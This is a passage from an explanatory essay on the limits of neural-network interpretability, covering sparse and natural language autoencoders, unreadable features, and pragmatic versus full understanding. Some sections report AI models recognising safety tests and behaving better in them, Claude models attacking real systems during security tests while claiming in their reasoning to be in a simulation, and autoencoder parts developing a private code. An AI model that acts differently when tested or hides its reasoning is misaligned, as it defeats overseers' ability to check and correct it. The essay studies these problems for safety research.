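One way to measure this error is to run the network on the rewritten activations and see how much worse it predicts text. Heap and colleagues divide this loss of performance by the loss from replacing the activations with zeros. If the network's average prediction error is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the rewritten activations and 10 with zeros, the result is 0.3/7, or about 4%. Zeros damage the network so badly that almost any replacement gets a low percentage on this measure. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a more demanding comparison. When an autoencoder with 16 million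 entries rewrote GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Also in 2024, Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the autoencoder's error from the original activation. That half is systematic rather than noise, but the finding doesn't show whether it contains missing concepts or distortions that the autoencoder introduced.

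Some dictionary entries have the opposite problem and are active too often. Researchers call them dense latents, often defined as entries active on more than 10% of words. They are hard to label because the many inputs that activate them rarely share an obvious topic. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a side effect of training the autoencoder. They removed the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the original ones had captured something in the network. Many of the original ones tracked ordinary properties, such as position in the text or part of speech.

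A feature may also need more than one direction, as with the circle of weekdays. Pierucci and colleagues note that language models use circles like this for modular arithmetic, in which counting wraps around. If the seven days are equally spaced, each is 51.4 degrees from the next, and a network can add three days to Saturday by rotating three steps around the circle, past Sunday and Monday, to Tuesday.

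Anyone who looked at just one of the circle's two dimensions would find it baffling. Measured along the line through Monday, the days have these values:

| Days | Value |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

Nothing in ordinary life pairs Wednesday with Saturday. A sparse autoencoder might avoid pairing them by giving each day its own entry, but seven well-labelled entries wouldn't show that the days form a circle, and the network needs that circle to do arithmetic with days.

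### Good labels in networks that have learned nothing

A high average explanation score may not show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter and leave the model. They also used the models' actual weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so repeated words had different vectors.

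For each autoencoder, they picked 100 entries at random, had a language model write an explanation for each entry, and scored each explanation by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained version. The result in smaller models fits an earlier one from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

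A random network can get good scores because its input isn't random. The word "Toronto" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random weights scramble it the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn an entry for "Toronto", and the label "the word Toronto" will be correct.

Heap and colleagues found a sign of this by measuring how widely an entry's activity spreads over different words:

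$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the entry's total activity that falls on word $i$. An entry that responds only to "Toronto" has an $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an $H$ of 3. $H$ rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if the entries became more abstract, but tended to stay low in the randomised models.

A person could use the labels in the random networks to predict when the entries would be active, so the labels weren't wrong. But they show that an average score may mostly measure how easy it is to recognise single words. Suppose a dictionary has 900 entries for particular words and 100 for abstract concepts. If people could understand all of the word entries but only half of the abstract ones, a researcher would still report that 95% of the entries are readable.

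### From activations to text and back

A newer method doesn't need a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of a single activation, and the reconstructor produces an activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original activation $h$.

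The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation and $\bar h$ is the average of all activations. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give one of 3, the FVE is 0.7.

Before the main training, the researchers trained both parts of each NLA on summaries of the original text, which gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance was still lost in the conversion to English and back.

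The missing part doesn't measure what English can't express. The FVE kept rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably have recovered more. The descriptions also had to be shorter than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may not leave room for every detail.

People may not understand the part that survives, either. The reconstructor is a modified copy of the original model, so if a description quotes the last few words of the text, the copy can process those words and arrive at much the same activation, even though the quotation doesn't show a reader what the model computed from them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study of NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the training goal just by repeating the original text word for word. The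 NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained sometimes quoted whole sentences, though quotation didn't dominate the descriptions.

The two parts might also develop a private code. In some early runs without the initial lessons, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose, so the reconstructor could use text that people couldn't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

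Šekrst and Geld object that a successful round trip shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Napoleon" whenever the text is about his wife Joséphine, and the reconstructor learns to turn "Napoleon" into the activation for Joséphine. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false. Descriptions from real NLAs contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and this rate hardly changed during training. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's description got the subject right but named a chronicle the passage never mentioned.

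Interventions give better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had captured something that affected the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but not that the wording correctly describes what the activation represents. For example, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" might change a belief about rewards or just act like a new instruction.

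### What lies outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separated the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words from the rest. They started by measuring how a small change to an activation affects what the model might say later:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

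The fraction is the rate at which the final layer's activation at position $t'$ changes with the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, where $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged this rate over positions in 1,000 passages, then combined it with the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, which gave a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of the activations you can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

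One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In the middle layers, the J-space typically held about 25 concepts at once and never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but its effects were large for its size. The researchers built a vector for each of a set of concepts by recording the model's activation when someone asked about that concept. On average, only 6–7% of a vector's variance was inside the J-space. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the part of the sport's vector inside the J-space for that of another sport put the new sport among the model's five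 most likely answers. Across all categories, this kind of swap worked in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the researchers swapped the rest of the vector instead, even with the two changes scaled to the same size.

So variance is a poor guide to influence. The 20–40% of the variance that NLAs lose could contain very important concepts or almost nothing important.

The experiments suggest that the 90% outside the J-space contains ordinary information that people can easily understand, such as character counts. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet no number appeared in the J-space during this task, and changing the J-space's numbers from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length directly, the number did appear, and the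 same change shifted the answer from 46 to 65. This suggests that the model had been breaking lines using a character count that wasn't yet available for it to report.

Gurnee and colleagues found that most sparse-autoencoder features lie outside the J-space, and that those outside it mainly handle low-level syntax and bookkeeping. According to Anthropic, speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts don't involve the J-space. People may still be able to understand features outside the J-space, because its boundary depends on what the model can readily put into words. The method also looks only for single tokens, so it can miss a familiar concept whose name takes several.

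The NLA results support the same conclusion. A reconstructor recovered at least 60% of the variance in activations from English descriptions, far more than the J-space contains. The two studies measured variance somewhat differently, and partly in different models, but much of what the NLAs recovered must lie outside the J-space. Some of this recovery may come from quotation, so it doesn't prove that people understand what lies outside the J-space.

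The J-space seems to matter most for reasoning that takes several steps. Removing its ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, left the model about as good as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. If multi-step reasoning mostly uses concepts that have names, people may be able to read the part of a model they most want to read. However, the researchers could only write test questions whose intermediate step has a name, such as "spider" or "China".

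### Finding what one looks for

That is an example of the search bias Pierucci and colleagues describe, in which researchers find familiar concepts because they search for them. Their point applies even to methods that don't start from a list of human concepts, because researchers usually judge the results by whether they can be labeled sensibly.

The bias is strong in the newest methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs to write like ordinary summaries, then penalised them for departing from that style. Gurnee and colleagues assigned every J-space direction a word from the model's vocabulary. Both choices make the output readable, but they would also lead a method to describe an unfamiliar concept in terms of the nearest familiar ones. If a model had a concept halfway between caution and politeness, an NLA might write "cautious, polite tone", and a reader would not notice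 that the concept was unfamiliar.

Search bias explains why untranslatable concepts could go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that they exist. Despite this bias, such a concept could still appear in a sparse autoencoder, either as a feature with a low explanation score or as part of the reconstruction error. Ordinary failures of the method appear in the same places, so the two are hard to tell apart.

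### Why a label might be missing

A bad choice of which parts to interpret is the first thing to rule out, since it has already misled people on a large scale. Klindt and colleagues took the 128 least interpretable of 256 neurons in one layer of an image network and grouped similar patterns of activity across them. Each group defined a new direction, and the images that most activated each direction looked more alike than the images that most activated the original neurons. The new directions were about as interpretable as those built from the 128 most interpretable neurons. A program judged how similar the images were, and it agreed only moderately with people, but the result shows how a group of neurons can contain interpretable features even when the individual neurons are hard to interpret.

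The explainer may also be too weak. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Someone who only asked the model directly would have underestimated what it represented.

NLAs can miss information too. Bazzani and Mossing also studied models trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. With longer training, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers suggest that training replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction. When a description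 leaves something out, the information may therefore be absent from the activation, training may not reward mentioning it, or the NLA may not yet have learned to do so. Trying other layers, other explainers and different amounts of training can help distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers can check whether a feature is an artefact by retraining the autoencoder and seeing whether the feature returns, as Sun and colleagues did for dense latents. They can also look for similar features in a randomised copy of the network. A feature that appears there too comes from the input or the network's design rather than from training. Such a feature could still influence a trained network, so this check can't replace an intervention.

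A feature that passes all these checks is a serious candidate for an unreadable concept. Pierucci and colleagues would look for one that recurs across prompts and datasets, has specific effects when altered, and can be found by independent methods, but whose labels keep changing. Suppose three explainers label the same feature "legal caution", "formal letters" and "past tense". Each label predicts it only slightly better than chance, yet strengthening the feature always makes the model ask for confirmation before acting. The researchers would know where the feature is and what it does, but not what it represents. It could still be a concept people haven't learned yet, so the next step would be to try to teach it, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.

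None of these studies put a random sample of influential features through all of these checks, so the share that people can't understand is still unknown. Drawing such a sample would be hard because features hidden in the reconstruction error aren't on any list. Even if people learned to predict all 100 features in a random sample, researchers could be 95% confident only that less than about 3% of the rest were unreadable. In a model with 100,000 influential features, that could be nearly 3,000.

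## What an unreadable remainder does to whole-model understanding

A few unreadable features can damage an explanation more than their number suggests. A network's behaviour usually depends on many features acting one after another, and a person who wants to follow a decision from input to output has to read all of them. If each of the $n$ steps in a chain is readable with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole chain is readable with probability

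$$P=p^n$$

If 95% of features are readable, a 20-step chain is fully readable only about 36% of the time. At 99%, a 50-step chain is fully readable about 61% of the time.

| Readable features | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 37% |

The formula applies to any set of features that a person must read in full, even if they don't form a single line, and such sets can be large. A circuit consists of the parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour and the connections between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier method whose circuits contain thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. For a 90% chance of reading all of a 1,000-feature circuit, people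 would have to be able to read all but about one feature in 9,500.

### Where the gaps fall

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose there are 100 chains of 20 steps each, and 100 of the 2,000 steps (5%) are unreadable. The number of fully readable chains could be anywhere from 0, if every chain contains one unreadable step, to 95, if the unreadable steps are all in the same five chains. If steps are unreadable independently of one another, we would expect about 36 fully readable chains.

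Some evidence suggests that unreadable features cluster. Most of the components that McGrath and colleagues couldn't interpret in AlphaZero came from its later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's multi-step reasoning relies heavily on concepts that have names, so chains of reasoning may be more readable than the average feature would suggest. But chains share steps, because later features reuse the results of earlier ones. For example, if one unreadable feature takes part in 60 of 100 chains, at most 40 can be fully readable.

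A chain with one unreadable step may still be worth reading. Suppose an auditor is studying the bank's network that decides which large payments skip a security check, and can read every feature in the chain except one, U. The auditor can see which earlier features feed into U and that a high value of U makes the network skip the check, but can't predict which payments will produce a high value. This hardly matters if U has only a slight effect on the decision. But if U determines the decision, the auditor can describe nearly the whole procedure and still not know which payments the bank will check.

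### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Suppose an auditor claims that a language model has a feature that tracks whether someone is testing it. One feature that passes the usual interventions is enough to establish this, whatever the unreadable features do. The claim that nothing in the model tracks testing covers every feature, including the ones nobody can read.

A failed search is still evidence. Say the auditor starts out 20% confident that the model has such a feature, and that the feature, if it exists, has a 95% chance of being readable. After reading everything readable and finding nothing, the auditor should be about 1.2% confident:

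$$\frac{0.2\times 0.05}{0.2\times 0.05+0.8}\approx 0.012$$

The 95% is an average over all features. If the model's way of tracking tests is unusual enough to have only a 50% chance of being readable, the same search leaves the probability at 11%. If it is certain to be unreadable, the probability stays at 20%. The chance of error also grows with the number of claims. An auditor who rules out 50 dangers, each with an independent 1.2% chance of being present anyway, has a 46% chance of being wrong about at least one.

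The auditor can only search for dangers that someone has thought of. Pierucci and colleagues call this a problem of "construct completeness". Safety tests cover deception, power seeking and other tendencies that people already have names for, but a model might act on an internal distinction that no one has named.

An auditor can sometimes establish that a network doesn't track a concept without reading any of its features. For example, a network can't track customers' ages if its input contains no information about age. But people can be badly wrong about what information an input contains. Before Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray, many radiologists would have used this argument to conclude that it was impossible.

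Most of the guarantees people want from interpretability are that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal. Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that models are too messy for researchers to understand them well enough to give robust guarantees. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

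### The compression argument

Even if people could read every feature, there might be too many for anyone to understand the network as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin with a contrast. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, yet nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Their argument goes roughly like this:

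1. To understand something, a person needs a compact description of it.
2. A network that performs well in a complicated domain has absorbed a great deal of detail from the world, and most of this detail can't be shortened.
3. Any description compact enough for a person therefore leaves out detail that the network needs to perform well.
4. So people can't understand such a network.

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. However many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones would still improve their play a lot. Everyday knowledge is like Go in this way. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones, and none of these facts follows from the others.

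Lillicrap and Kording also distinguish brains from gases, which a few numbers can summarise. They argue that gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may store information from any time since birth. The weights of a trained network seem more like brain cells in this respect.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times as much. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A summary may cover the typical cases, but it loses the rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones.

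A network's file size exaggerates how much there is to understand, because networks contain a lot of redundancy. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers can shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is still far too many to explain in a paragraph, and the smaller networks aren't readable either.

A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes an explanation must reproduce what the network does. People can understand how a dictionary works without knowing the words in it. The entries are in alphabetical order, and each one gives a meaning. A network might store thousands of facts about balloons and use a simple procedure to look them up. The facts can't be shortened, but the procedure might be easy to explain. This reply fails when the procedure and the facts are inseparable, as in the bank's sum of 200 facts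 with patternless signs. It also doesn't help with rare cases, since someone who knows how a dictionary works still can't tell which entries contain mistakes.

Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have proved that understanding is impossible. They suggest that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They think a good test of this language would be whether someone could use it to write a powerful network without training one.

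### Reading only the parts one needs

Another reply is that nobody needs to hold the whole model in mind. Suppose researchers split a model into a million features and write a 20-word description of each. At 250 words a minute, reading all 20 million words would take about 33 working weeks, and the reader would forget nearly everything. But someone with a particular question could look up just the forty features relevant to it, much as people use an encyclopedia.

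This reply succeeds against the compression argument as an objection to interpreting individual concepts. People might be able to interpret every influential concept, one at a time, even in a model that no one could ever learn in full.

Examining only the relevant parts of a model is a less successful way to answer questions about it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao, defends the goal of full understanding. A commenter on the post considers loading the relevant detail for each question, but objects that a person would still need to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. For example, claiming that forty features are the relevant ones also means claiming that no others would change the answer.

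The commenter adds that even approximate answers are hard to get, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers remove. Suppose one part adds 4 points to the score of the correct answer, and a later part subtracts 3 points whenever that score is high. If a researcher removes the first part, the second stops subtracting, and the score falls by only 1 point. The researcher might conclude that the first part barely matters and leave it out of the explanation. The same effect could make an influential concept look unimportant in an ablation test.

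### Pursuing full understanding anyway

Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible but thinks the benefits justify trying. He compares current methods to finding a bug in a program by making it print a few values at a time, which gives small and sometimes misleading clues. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

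One of the tests he proposes would measure how much the network's performance depends on the unreadable remainder. Researchers would use the written explanation of each feature to predict its activation, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and check whether the network still performed as well. If the unexplained features mattered, performance would fall. This test is much stricter than scoring explanations one at a time, because errors in different features can build up as they pass through the network.

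According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as room for improvement and points to progress since 2022, when the best-known circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads (parts that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Newer methods explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that researchers trained specially to be readable.

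The drawback is a long wait for an uncertain result. Gao also worries about incentives, since a researcher who uses a stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

### Settling for what a task requires

By contrast, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering and now measures its progress on specific tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons, including self-repair, superposition across layers, and sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors, which show no sign of disappearing.

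The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing safety tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved especially well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this awareness by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This repaired the test, even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

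The researchers showed that the model could still misbehave. If the rate of misbehaviour had stayed at 0%, they couldn't have concluded that the model was safe, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of being tested. When behaviour does change, it can also be hard to tell whether the cause is reduced awareness or a side effect of altering the activations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott had written a few months earlier that interpretability had produced almost no returns. The Sonnet case counts against that claim, but it supports their preference for top-down methods such as representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, without tracing how each neuron contributes. Subtracting a direction for test awareness is a method of this kind, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

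Testing a method on tasks can also show that it helps less than researchers expected. A Google DeepMind team expected a classifier built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better on new types of data than an ordinary probe. It mostly didn't, and the team says it learned more from such tests than from months of reducing reconstruction error. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

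Researchers may get better at the task without getting better at the problem it stands for. The team's own example is a lie detector that only catches a model when it thinks "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that under this approach only work that improves a metric survives, whether or not it leads to understanding. Another critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical benefits of their theories. Defenders of the approach reply that most progress comes from modest steps.

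Pragmatic interpretability and whole-model decomposition could both turn out to be useful. A pragmatic researcher can ignore an unreadable feature until a task fails because of it, but for someone who wants to decompose the whole model, any unreadable feature counts as a failure from the start.

### Using a feature that nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to work with an unreadable feature without interpreting it. They distinguish designation, which identifies a feature, from interpretation, which explains what it represents. A set of coordinates is enough to designate a feature. Researchers can then measure when it is active, which other features it resembles, and what happens when they change it.

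The bank could do this with U even if nobody knows what U means. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 large payments are fraudulent, and that U is high for 80 of these and for 2% of the honest ones. If staff review every payment with a high U, they will look at about 2,080 payments and catch 80% of the fraud. About 4% of the payments they review will be fraudulent, compared with 0.1% if they chose payments at random.

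Medicine often works like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But they could test aspirin on the people who were going to take it, whereas a model may soon face situations nobody tested. If the bank expands into another country, U might become high for ordinary payments there or stay low for a new type of fraud. Someone who knew what U tracked might see this coming, but the bank doesn't know and would have to wait for the data.

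Pierucci and colleagues argue that control may sometimes have to come before understanding. Their paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well their method would work on a real feature that nobody can read. The method also covers only features that researchers have located, so it does not protect against an unreadable feature hidden in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### Letting an AI system do the explaining

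An AI system could read far more than a person. Gao and colleagues expect that researchers may need automated methods to make sense of the huge circuits behind complex behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording mention that a superhuman AI might understand a network that no human can.

A person who can't predict the model's behavior in new cases without an AI explainer has to rely on the explainer's predictions, so their understanding depends on whether it is trustworthy. An explainer that is right about 98% of features, with independent errors, would get every step of a 20-step chain right only about 67% of the time.

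Errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. Suppose an AI explains 100,000 features and gives misleading explanations of ten that matter for safety. A person who checks 1,000 explanations at random has about a 10% chance of checking any of the ten misleading ones.

A model's account of its own reasoning deserves particular caution. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2026 investigation after several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that its surroundings were real. But making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then revised its earlier interpretation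 and warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Looking inside the models gave weak evidence that some of their statements were more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Using a separate model as the explainer avoids some of these problems, but not all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations from natural language autoencoders often contain false claims about the text. People can check a positive claim with an intervention, as those researchers did with the planned rhyme. But a report that nothing dangerous was found gives them no particular feature to intervene on.

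### Training networks to be readable

Engineers can try to build a network with no unreadable parts instead of explaining an existing one. In a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak, and then identifies the species using only those predictions.

This reduces accuracy whenever the list omits something useful. If two equally common species differ only in a fine texture that isn't on the list, the network can only guess between them. Engineers can add a few unlabelled values to carry the missing information, but then part of the network is unreadable again. Information can also leak through the labelled values. If the network gives "yellow wings" a value of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for the other, later layers can use the difference to tell them apart, even though it has nothing to do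 with wing colour.

Gao and colleagues took a less restrictive approach. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched the models for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

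One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. One shows that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside this circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

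Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested if this average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, which is correct, but two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model classifies the nested list as flat. The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and tests confirmed it, a demanding standard that few interpretability results meet. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

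Zero weights also make it easier to prove that nothing else directly influences a circuit. The four components that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person can check all 41 and rule out any other direct influence. In an ordinary network of the same width, a single neuron could take input from about 2,000 places.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this type of model ever to match the most capable ones. Some of the extra computation comes from neurons that stop working during training and from the difficulty of computing efficiently with scattered weights, so it isn't a measure of how much ordinary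 networks gain from unreadable concepts.

To get around the extra computation that sparse models need, the researchers tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. They suggest using this method to study only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception.

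Even the sparse models are far from fully readable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights instead of whole circuits. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. Zeros are trivial to interpret, so counting them makes the result look much better. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and people can explain half of the nonzero weights, they can explain more than 99.9% of all the weights but only half of the weights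 that do anything.
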